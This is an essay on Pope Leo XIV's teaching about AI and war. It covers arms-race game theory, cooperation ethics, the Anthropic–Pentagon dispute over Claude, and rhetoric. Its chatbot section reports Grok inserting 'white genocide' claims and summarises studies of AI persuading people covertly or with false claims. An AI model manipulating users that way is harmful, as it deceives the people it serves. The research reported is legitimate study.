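Leo XIV answers the realists in paragraphs 205 and 218 of the encyclical by distinguishing false realism from healthy realism. False realism, he writes, "insists that there is no alternative" to war and military power. Other passages suggest what a healthier kind would take into account. In paragraph 195 he observes that starting a war is much easier than stopping it, yet people hardly discuss prevention. At his November audience he said that the Council's teaching is "not at all naïve" because it recognises human sin and the need to keep rebuilding peace.

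This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an arms race is inevitable, but it doesn't help a defence minister who accepts that there are alternatives and believes a neighbouring country has rejected them.

### A model with two states

A simple model makes it easier to see what a change of heart could do for that minister. Two rival states each choose whether to build drones that hunt people on their own. A state that doesn't build them keeps ordinary weapons and human operators, so it can still fight. Each number is how much one government likes an outcome, taking safety, cost and prestige together.

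| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We restrain | 4 | 0 |
| We build | 3 | 2 |

Both governments like mutual restraint best, but restraining alone is the worst outcome, so a government has to guess what its rival will do. If the rival restrains with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as building when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or when *p* is at least two thirds.

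Suppose each government thinks there is an even chance that the other will show restraint. Restraint then has an expected value of 2 and building 2.5, so both build and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 4 each. Each then sees the other building and feels its suspicion was correct. This is close to John XXIII's picture of countries arming out of fear, and his remedy of mutual trust works here, because both choose restraint if each side's confidence rises from 50% to 70%.

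Now suppose that building alone is worth 5, because the government values dominating its rival more than being at peace with it. Building is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*. Even a government certain that its rival will restrain itself does better by building, so trust is useless and may even lead to an attack. Economists call this second game a prisoner's dilemma and the first one a stag hunt.

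| Value of building alone | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 3.5 | 80% |
| 4 | 100% |
| 5 | No amount is enough |

A change of heart could therefore alter either what a government believes about its rival or how much it wants to dominate. John wrote mostly about these beliefs. Leo's attack on a "culture of power" and his call to free AI from the logic of domination address the desire to dominate, which matters more in the model because it determines whether trust can help at all.

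Trust also has to be accurate. If a government puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 80% when it is really 40%, showing restraint earns it 1.6 on average, while building would have earned 2.4. A country gains nothing by giving up its own hostility unless its rival's conduct changes too. This is the realists' best point, and it's why John wanted everyone to disarm together.

Self-defence can make restraint easier, because a well-defended country risks less by trusting its neighbour. If ordinary weapons raise the value of restraining alone from 0 to 1, the trust needed in the first game falls from two thirds to one half. Leo's acceptance of legitimate defence may therefore help his case for disarmament. But some defensive weapons look threatening to a rival, and those could reduce its trust.

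The numbers are invented, and the model is greatly simplified. It treats a government as one person, though generals, voters and arms companies want different things. It also includes only two states. If a state faced two rivals and restraint were safe only when both restrained, an independent 80% chance of restraint by each would give a 64% chance that both did, just under the two thirds needed.

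The model also has only one round, which may make the second game look more hopeless than it is. If the states keep choosing, and each will build forever once the other has built, a state that builds first gains 1 immediately, by getting 5 instead of 4, but loses 2 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always at least one in three, the expected losses equal or exceed the gain, and even states that want to dominate can sensibly restrain themselves. But each has to notice when the other builds, which is difficult with weapons that differ only in their software.

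The model also leaves out right and wrong. Leo forbids giving lethal decisions to machines whatever the rival does, so under his teaching a government must keep a person in charge of them even when its outcome in the table is 0, which for an invaded country could mean occupation.

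## What can engineers, soldiers and investors refuse to do?

Engineers can decline to build a weapon, soldiers must disobey an order that is plainly criminal, and investors can keep their money out of arms companies. Usually someone else then does the work or puts up the money. Refusal has more effect when nobody can replace the person in time, as when a soldier won't fire.

In paragraph 209 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV criticises researchers who treat their own part in the work as morally neutral. A programmer who improves software that recognises lorries in video can easily take this view, saying that the same code counts traffic and that somebody else decides what to bomb.

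### How Catholic moralists judge a helper

Catholic moralists judge engineers, soldiers and investors by the rules on cooperation in wrongdoing, which means helping someone else do wrong. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the opinion that a servant who carries a ladder so his master can climb in and rape a woman commits no grave sin if he does it only for fear of losing his job. Later moralists, especially Alphonsus Liguori in the eighteenth century, worked out when a helper's reasons excuse him.

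Catholic moral theologians start with the helper's intention. A helper who shares the wrongdoer's aim cooperates "formally", and no amount of pressure justifies that. A helper who doesn't share it cooperates "materially", which can be permissible. Whether it is depends partly on how close the help comes to the act, since closer help needs a stronger reason.

Necessity covers both how much the helper would lose by refusing and whether the wrongdoer could manage without that helper. A parent who would lose the family's only income has a better excuse than someone who would miss a bonus. A specialist nobody can replace needs a much better reason to help than one of a thousand contractors. "Someone else would do it" is therefore a partial excuse for distant help, but it doesn't excuse willing help.

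Suppose Leo is right that nobody may build a drone that hunts people without an operator. The rules would then give roughly these results:

| Helper | Shares the aim? | Closeness | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who removes the operator's approval step and wants the drone to hunt alone | Yes | Very close | Wrong, whatever refusal would cost |
| Engineer who removes it reluctantly, on instructions | No | Very close | Almost certainly wrong |
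| Researcher who improves image recognition, knowing the drone's maker will use it | No | In between | Depends on the reason for helping and on who else could do it |
| Cook in the drone factory's canteen | No | Remote | Permissible |

Paragraph 209 is most useful for the researcher. Her work may be permissible, but it isn't neutral, because she needs a reason for it.

### Google leaves Project Maven

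In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would let the contract lapse the following year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons. The protesters' letter had changed Google's policy for almost seven years, but it didn't keep AI out of targeting. Under the rules on cooperation, the protesters could still have been right to refuse, because people are responsible for their own help whatever others do.

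### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

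In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

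Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that many other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use an emergency law to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

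The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the "supply-chain risk" label. The government more typically gives this label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The war with Iran began a day later, and American forces used Claude to help plan strikes. On 6 March the Pentagon gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude.

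Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in March. The administration then removed the labels at issue in that case and let its employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it, and noted the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

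The appeals court in Washington, which handles cases under the other statute, ruled the opposite way. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second label during a war, and on 25 September it upheld that label 2–1. The majority didn't doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law's definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Catholic moralists, by contrast, start with the reason for an act. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing and being called a threat.

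Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The second label remains in effect in the meantime. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

The government has a serious argument about democracy. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, speaking for the Justice Department, said military authority belongs to the president and the Department of War, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and Leo himself has complained about the influence of private interests on states. Still, a company that declines to sell something isn't exercising military authority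 as long as the army can buy elsewhere, which Hegseth said it could. The government's argument would be stronger if one company's models were far better than all the others.

### What Anthropic's refusal changed

Rivals quickly offered to do the work. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted "all lawful uses", according to press reports, and within hours of Trump's order OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said that it, like Anthropic, ruled out domestic mass surveillance. But its published terms barred its models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, and by September it was doing so. On autonomous weapons, Anthropic's refusal seems mainly to have changed which company supplies the model.

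Some of the other effects went against what Anthropic wanted. Freedberg's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June called for closer work with AI companies that comply with the Pentagon's demands, and ordered a sweeping revision of earlier guardrails on military AI. In Congress, the dispute may have helped the company's side. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a defence bill that would forbid the government from labelling a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had also approved rules on military AI. It's hard to say how much of this would have happened without the dispute.

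Anthropic's refusal was also narrower than the Church's, as Fourteen Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) pointed out in a brief supporting the company. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because today's models aren't reliable enough. The theologians hold that a person must judge, in each particular case, whether an attack is proportionate and spares civilians, so no autonomous weapon could ever meet that requirement. Charles Camosy, one of the fourteen, said in Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026) that "War is a human activity". The theologians' objection would therefore still apply even if Claude became reliable enough to remove Anthropic's stated reason.

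The two prohibitions also didn't stop Claude from helping to rank targets in Iran. Under the rules on cooperation, that is material help, and fairly close to the killing. Whether it was acceptable depends largely on how well officers checked the results, which Anthropic had no way to know. The company had asked about one earlier operation, the capture of Venezuela's president in January. The Pentagon later cited an executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude as a reason to distrust the company, though Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. A supplier can hardly judge its part in a killing if it can't see how the military uses its product and is distrusted for asking.

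### The case for staying

If scrupulous engineers leave military projects, less scrupulous people will remain. An engineer inside Palantir, unlike a protester outside, could add a check against a public map, which might have flagged the school at Minab. John Paul II accepted similar reasoning about legislators in 1995, when he wrote that a politician who can't overturn a law permitting abortion may vote for a less harmful one, provided that his opposition to abortion is well known. The Church itself has talked with the AI industry for more than a decade through meetings called the Minerva Dialogues, according to the Arms Control Association.

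Staying has its own dangers. An employer can point to its conscientious staff as proof that a project is ethical, and people who have made several small concessions find the next one easier. John Paul's proviso helps, because an engineer who has said openly where she would stop can't later change her limit without others noticing.

The case also assumes that the customer will let such people influence the product. Anthropic's experience is discouraging. It stayed for as long as it could, conceded most of what the Pentagon asked, and lost the relationship because it refused the rest. Under the appeals court's reading of the law, how a company trains its model can itself count as a security risk.

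### What a soldier can refuse

Soldiers have less freedom than engineers to walk away, but the law requires them to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, obeying such orders is no defence to a war crime. The Catechism similarly teaches that blind obedience doesn't excuse people who carry them out.

In 1958 an Israeli judge gave the best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order, writing that a black flag flies above it. The case concerned border police who had shot dead nearly 50 Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim two years earlier. The villagers were coming home from work, unaware of a new curfew. Officers near other villages had received the same instructions and mostly let people pass. Their refusal saved those villagers because nobody else came to carry out the order.

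Conscientious objection is different, since the objector asks to be released from lawful duties. American law exempts only people who oppose all war. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against Louis Negre, a Catholic soldier who considered the Vietnam War unjust by his Church's own criteria. Later that year the US bishops called for the law to recognise objections to particular wars, but they did not succeed. A soldier who would carry a rifle but not launch an autonomous drone would fail the same test as Negre.

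German law gave more protection to Major Florian Pfaff. In 2003 he refused to work on army software because his superiors couldn't rule out that it would support the war in Iraq. A military court demoted him. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared him on grounds of freedom of conscience, though the army carried on with the software.

### Refusing an order nobody can explain

The rule that soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders doesn't help someone who sees only coordinates. An order to strike a building on a military list looks lawful, and the crew who fired at Minab had no obvious reason to disobey. Soldiers also can't treat every order as criminal just because a neural network was involved.

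The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. An officer who has had no means of checking a target can therefore decline to confirm it, and can ask how old the target's record is and which evidence didn't come from the targeting software. The officer needs no special exemption for conscience, because he or she is asking for the law to be followed.

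Knowing the software's error rate can also help an officer refuse a strike. In the invented city described earlier, 52% of the people the software flagged were civilians. An officer who knew that figure could see, without understanding the software, that any name on the list, taken alone, more likely than not belonged to a civilian. Approving a strike because of the listing alone would be plainly unlawful. A commander who withholds the figure from reviewers takes away one of their best grounds for refusing.

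Stanislav Petrov had independent grounds to doubt the computer on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. He couldn't tell why it had raised the alarm, but he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar hadn't confirmed any. He correctly reported a false alarm. He was not refusing an order to fire, and he later admitted that he hadn't been certain.

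An officer who reviews ordinary targets is much easier to replace than Petrov was that night. If one officer rejects a file, a commander can send it to another. The rejection saves lives only if the army records it and requires someone to answer the objection before the strike. Even when it saves no one, the rejection may matter to the officer. The USCCB's summary of the encyclical includes soldiers among the people harmed when acts of war become less human.

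### What Catholic investors may own

The Vatican's investment policy, in force since September 2022, excludes all investment in the weapons and defence industries. The US bishops' guidelines, revised in 2021, focus mainly on arms that conflict with Catholic teaching on war, such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. *Mensuram Bonam*, a guide for Catholic investors published by the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences in 2022, lists armaments among the areas investors may need to exclude.

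None of the three has a separate category for AI weapons. A company that makes autonomous drones is an arms company, so the Vatican's policy already excludes it. Software firms are harder to classify. Stock indexes class Palantir as a software company, so the managers of a fund that screens by industry could buy its shares without realizing that armies use its product to choose targets.

Many funds exclude companies that earn more than a fixed share of their revenue from weapons, often 5%. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Even if a fund counted all of that as weapons income, any company with annual revenue above $2 billion would pass a 5% limit. A revenue limit measures how much a company depends on arms, but not how close its help comes to the killing, which is what the rules on cooperation concern. Even a small contract can involve a company very closely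 in killing. Catholic funds that want to apply paragraph 209 would need to examine what the software does.

Selling shares seldom hurts a large company, because another investor buys them and the company loses no cash. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that ethical divestment has had too little effect on companies' cost of capital to change what they do. The seller still avoids profiting from the weapon, which may be reason enough to sell. Refusing to fund a young drone company directly is more likely to matter, since start-ups need new money and have fewer places to get it.

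Investors who keep their shares can vote. In 2019 the Sisters of St Joseph of Brentwood, an order of Catholic nuns, asked Amazon's shareholders to stop the company selling facial recognition software to governments unless it could show that the software didn't endanger civil rights. The proposal won about 2% of the vote, though more than a quarter backed a related call for an independent study. A year later Amazon suspended sales of the software to the police. By then the murder of George Floyd had set off protests across the United States, so it is uncertain how much the nuns influenced the decision.

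The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, an investor group whose members include many Catholic orders, supported Anthropic in the appeals court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Anthropic had told the court that the label could lead to cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A company under that pressure will find it easier to keep refusing if its own investors aren't asking it to give in.

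## What would it mean to disarm language?

For Francis and Leo XIV, disarming language means giving up words that stir up hatred or excuse violence. Leo also asks people to denounce injustice, so it doesn't mean keeping quiet about wrongdoing. Experiments suggest that some kinds of language make people more willing to hurt others, but there is much less evidence about how much words contribute to causing wars.

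### From a hospital letter to a fast from insults

Francis made the appeal in a letter to the editor of the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera, dated 14 March 2025 and sent from the Gemelli hospital in Rome about five weeks before he died. He wrote, "We must disarm words, to disarm minds and disarm the Earth." He added that words are never only words, because they are "facts that shape human environments". In a commentary on the letter, Vatican News (2025) criticized simplified language and demonization at a time when leaders negotiate on television.

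Leo took up the appeal four days after his election, when he met the journalists who had covered it. In his *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV to Representatives of the Media* (2025), he asked them to free communication of prejudice, resentment, fanaticism and hatred, and said, "Let us disarm words and we will help to disarm the world." The word "help" makes the claim fairly modest, since it leaves room for other causes of war.

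He turned the idea into a practical exercise for Lent, the weeks of fasting before Easter. In *Listening and Fasting* (Leo XIV, 2026), he asked Catholics to abstain from slander, harsh words and rash judgment, including at home, on social media and in political debates.

Leo's November warning about weaponizing "even thoughts and words" originated in his World Day of Peace message, where his examples were religious. When Czerny presented that message, he linked the temptation to weaponize them to the wish for power over others, which Augustine called *libido dominandi*, the lust to dominate. Moral language can also serve that wish, as Leo's complaint about the misuse of just war theory suggests.

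These texts cover subjects ranging from gossip to holy war. The four practices that bear most directly on killing are dehumanizing an enemy, describing killing in bland terms, claiming God's blessing for a war, and spreading propaganda by machine. They work differently, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Calling people animals

On 9 October 2023, two days after Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the Israeli defence minister Yoav Gallant announced a complete siege of Gaza and said, "We are fighting human animals." His defenders said he meant Hamas, but the siege cut off food, fuel and electricity to about two million people, most of them civilians.

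The psychologist Albert Bandura and two colleagues tested the effect of such words in 1975. Students supervised a group of strangers and could punish the group's bad decisions with what they believed were electric shocks. Some students overheard an assistant call the strangers "an animalistic, rotten bunch", while others heard praise or no description. Those who heard the insult chose the strongest shocks. The students had no quarrel with the strangers, so the words probably caused the difference. But giving shocks in a laboratory is very different from deciding to bomb a city.

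Later researchers asked people directly how human they considered other groups. In a 2015 paper, Nour Kteily and colleagues showed participants the familiar drawing of an ape gradually turning into an upright man and asked them to place groups along it. Americans who placed Arabs or Muslims lower tended to support harsher policies against them, such as torture. Such surveys can't show whether the low rating or the hostility came first, because someone who already wants to hurt a group may describe it as less human to justify hurting it.

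In 2017, Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham found across five studies that dehumanizing victims made people more willing to harm them for gain, such as money, but not as a moral punishment. Someone who wants revenge usually wants the victim to understand why they are suffering, which an animal can't do. If this holds in war, getting rid of animal insults could restrain soldiers who don't care about their victims but would do little to restrain those who think their victims are evil.

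The best evidence from real violence comes from Rwanda, where the radio station RTLM called Tutsis cockroaches before and during the genocide of 1994. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages with good and bad reception, which depended largely on the hills between a village and the transmitters. He estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly a tenth of the violence. But RTLM also read out names and told listeners that the authorities wanted Tutsis dead, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the insults. The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed convicted perpetrators, thought the radio mattered less than pressure from officials and neighbours.

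### Bland words and scores

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Vladimir Putin announced a "special military operation". The phrase contains no insult, but it leaves out the people the operation would kill and could just as easily describe a rescue.

In experiments with 1,906 Americans, Alexander Walker and colleagues (2021) found that people judged the same action more favourably when it was described in bland terms, such as "enhanced interrogation" instead of "torture". A detailed description of the action reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Participants also considered both kinds of wording largely truthful, so a speaker can make violence sound more acceptable without seeming to lie.

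According to +972 magazine's disputed account, Israel's Lavender targeting software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The score drew on clues such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones. Officers then set a cut-off, and everyone above it became a potential target. Calling someone a "target" leaves out the uncertainty in the score and the reasons for it. Someone who often changes phones, for example, may be a fighter or may have repeatedly had to flee home.

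Suppose such a score were perfectly calibrated, so that 65 of every 100 people who scored 65 were fighters. An army first treats everyone above 70 as a target. After a few weeks it runs short of names and lowers the cut-off to 60, which adds 3,000 people with an average score of 65. About 1,050 of them are civilians. The army now calls all 3,000 "targets", although they have done nothing new and their scores have not changed.

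Engineers could replace the word "target" on the screen with a sentence saying that about 35 of every 100 people with this score are civilians. Walker's results suggest that such detail would weaken the label's effect, although it's unclear whether officers who saw the sentence every day would keep noticing it.

Not every technical term is a euphemism. "Military objective" has a legal definition, and an officer who uses the term properly has to ask whether a building meets it. Soldiers under fire also need short words. But short words become a problem when they are all that anyone reads before approving a strike.

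### Claiming God's blessing for the war with Iran

On 25 March 2026, less than a month into the war with Iran, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth led a livestreamed Christian service at the Pentagon. He asked God to "let every round find its mark" and to grant "overwhelming violence of action against those who deserve no mercy" (Stanley, *At Pentagon Christian service, Hegseth prays for violence*, Associated Press, 2026). Hegseth said a military chaplain had first given the prayer to the troops who captured Venezuela's president. He also prayed for "wicked souls" to go to the "eternal damnation prepared for them" (Army Times, 2026).

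Hegseth's language was the opposite of bland, but it wasn't quite dehumanizing either, since only a person can be wicked or damned. Rai and colleagues' findings suggest that such language could be harder to counter, because reminding a believer that the enemy is human doesn't contradict it.

In his Palm Sunday homily four days later, Leo called Jesus the "King of Peace", whom "no one can use to justify war", and said that God "does not listen to the prayers of those who wage war", as Winfield (2026) reported in *God isn’t pro-war, Pope clarifies*. He then quoted Isaiah: "I will not listen: your hands are full of blood" (DW, 2026).

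According to Staples, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, defended prayer for the troops as "a very noble thing to do" and said that service members appreciated it. That is a good answer to anyone who objects to praying that soldiers come home safely, but it doesn't address the claim that the enemy deserves no mercy. Under the laws of war, an order to leave no survivors is a crime. Hegseth was praying and gave no such order, but soldiers who hear their own defense secretary say that the enemy deserves no mercy may find it harder to accept a surrender.

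President Trump used similar language the following Saturday. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he gave Iran 48 hours to make a deal or reopen the Strait of Hormuz in a post that threatened "all hell will reign down on them" and added "Glory be to GOD!" The next day, Easter Sunday, Leo described dialogue and peace as the "true strength" of Jesus. Leo named no opponent on either Sunday.

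Hegseth's supporters point out that American leaders have long mixed faith and war, and that Franklin Roosevelt backed giving Bibles to troops. Stanley quotes the historian Ronit Stahl, who agrees that general references to God are common but considers such specifically Christian language new for a defence secretary. Winfield wrote that leaders on all sides of the Iran war had used religion to justify their actions, and that Russia's Orthodox Church had called the invasion of Ukraine a "holy war".

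Taken literally, Leo's sentence would mean that God ignores the prayers of a Ukrainian soldier defending Kharkiv, because that soldier also wages war. Leo accepts legitimate defence, so he presumably didn't mean this. The passage from Isaiah supports a narrower reading, in which God's response depends on what people are doing while they pray. In the next verses, the prophet tells his hearers to stop doing evil, seek justice and help the oppressed.

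In 2007, Brad Bushman and colleagues tested whether reading that God approves of violence makes people more aggressive. Nearly 500 students, at a religious university in Utah and a more secular one in Amsterdam, read a story about a murder and the revenge that followed. Half of them read a version with an added sentence in which God commanded the revenge. The students then played a game in which they could blast an opponent with loud noise, and those who had read the added sentence chose the loudest setting more often. The effect was stronger among believers but also appeared among nonbelievers. The study supports Leo's worry that such language can make people more aggressive, though it measured aggression only over a few minutes and only through noise.

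### Propaganda by chatbot

In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed at once because the claims were out of place. A government or company that wanted to turn people against an enemy would probably try to make its influence harder to notice.

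Chatbots are good at persuading people who sit down to talk with them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. Across the first two experiments combined, AI moved opinions by about 14 points on average, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral. Elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, moved them by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research.

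AI won mainly by saying more, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to professional fundraisers. Among the people whom the researchers could survey again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

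The results were very different when the chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave an assistant they had built to 3,160 American voters. For eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

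| | Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical amount of argument | 54 words in a conversation where it came up | 212 words |

The one-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, and four in ten people in the quiet group never encountered the argument. Even though the effort was restrained, users in that group found the assistant slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

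Both studies can be right, because Hackenburg's team measured what AI can do once it has someone's attention, while Velez and colleagues measured how rarely people give it that attention in ordinary use.

Neither team measured support for a war, hatred of an enemy or willingness to fight. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they would expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue. Only 0.7% of conversations on their platform concerned the war with Iran. People in a country under attack would surely ask about the war more often, which would give a dishonest chatbot more chances to mislead them, but they might also have stronger opinions and more relatives to ask. A government at war can also use television, schools and censorship, so a chatbot would seldom be its only means of influence.

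The experiments also show that the advice to speak gently is incomplete. AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, and people found it more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the fundraisers. Judged only by Leo's Lenten advice about harsh words, such a chatbot would need little correction, even if half its claims were false. His address to journalists is more useful here because he asked them never to separate the search for truth from love.

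### Could gentle speech protect aggressors?

People who live under bombardment may reasonably suspect that an appeal for gentler words is an appeal to stop accusing the bomber. The Lenten message could encourage that reading, since Leo asks people not to speak ill of those "who are not present and cannot defend themselves", which could include a foreign dictator. But the Catechism allows people to reveal someone's faults when they have an "objectively valid reason", such as warning others about a war crime.

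Leo also calls on people to denounce wrongdoing. In his Lenten message, he tells Catholics to listen to the "cry of the oppressed". In the World Day of Peace message, he writes that "it is necessary to denounce" the private interests pushing states towards military AI, and he calls the use of religion to justify violence blasphemy. He seems to object to contempt and falsehood but to accept strong words about what people have done.

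The difference between an accusation and an insult is usually clear in practice. "Russian soldiers killed civilians in Bucha" is an accusation that investigators can check, and it doesn't accuse other Russians. Many Ukrainians also call Russian soldiers "orcs", after the monsters in Tolkien's novels. Their anger is understandable, but the word applies to a conscript who surrenders as well as to a murderer, and it adds no evidence against either.

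The objection applies more to how popes speak than to what they teach. The Vatican wants to remain acceptable to both sides as a possible mediator, so popes often condemn a war without saying who started it. A Russian official could have agreed with the whole Palm Sunday homily and assumed that Leo meant the Americans. This diplomatic silence may sometimes help to free prisoners or start talks, but it isn't the same as disarmed language, and victims have good reason to complain about it.

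### Could it serve censors?

A government can call almost any criticism hatred, so "disarm words" would be a dangerous phrase in a law. But when Leo used the phrase with journalists in May 2025, he also asked for the release of imprisoned reporters and called free speech and the press a "precious gift". His Lenten fast is voluntary and applies only to the speaker's own words, unlike censorship.

Some speech does warrant prosecution. In 2003 the UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of RTLM, of inciting genocide, and few defenders of free speech would want him acquitted. A great deal of hateful speech is worse than an insult but doesn't urge anyone to act, and countries treat it very differently. Leo has not said where he would draw the line.

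In Russia, both the state and the Church have enforced the language of war. The media regulator told news outlets not to call the invasion of Ukraine a war, and then in March 2022 the state introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about its armed forces. Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, told priests to say a prayer for Russia's victory. Ioann Koval, a priest in Moscow, said "peace" instead of "victory", and in May 2023 a church court expelled him from the priesthood.

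## Can religious dialogue and education change attitudes to war?

People who spend weeks studying or playing sport with members of another religion often treat them better afterwards, and a respected preacher can make listeners more forgiving. There is much less evidence that dialogue or education changes what people think about war. Most people surveyed already agree with Leo XIV on autonomous weapons, so public attitudes may not be the main obstacle.

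### Why Leo gives religions an "essential role"

In his November address, Leo XIV gave religions a role in changing attitudes to war immediately after recalling John XXIII's teaching about souls. If an arms race can't end until people's fears change, someone has to address those fears, and foreign ministries are badly placed to do it. Religions run schools, gather people every week and have long experience of asking them to repent and forgive. They can also withhold the blessing that governments at war often want for the fighting.

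"Essential" is a strong word, though. After the Second World War, France and Germany sent millions of young people to each other's countries, largely through a secular exchange office that the two governments set up in 1963. Religion played some part in the reconciliation, since Charles de Gaulle and Konrad Adenauer, both Catholics, had attended Mass together in Reims in 1962. Religions can also spread hostility as effectively as forgiveness. Leo's claim is most plausible in religious societies, where clergy may oppose peacemakers who ignore them.

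### Sixty years of Catholic dialogue

Catholic dialogue with other religions grew out of an effort to correct the Church's teaching about Jews. Jules Isaac, a French Jewish historian who lost his wife and daughter in the Holocaust, had studied how Christian teaching bred contempt for Jews, and he took his case to Pope John XXIII in 1960. According to the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, John asked Cardinal Augustin Bea to draft a text on relations with the Jewish people. The bishops of the Second Vatican Council widened it to cover other religions and issued it in 1965 as *Nostra Aetate*, which rejected the idea that Jews as a people were guilty of Jesus's death. This is probably the best Catholic example of what Leo wants, because the Church stopped teaching something that had made people hate Jews.

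On 27 October 1986 John Paul II brought leaders of many religions to Assisi to pray for peace, and asked everyone at war to stop fighting for the day. Several governments and rebel groups agreed, but the wars continued afterwards. The Community of Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay movement, has kept the meetings going. Leo XIV (2026) said in *Video Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to the Participants* that this work had "borne much fruit", but gave no examples.

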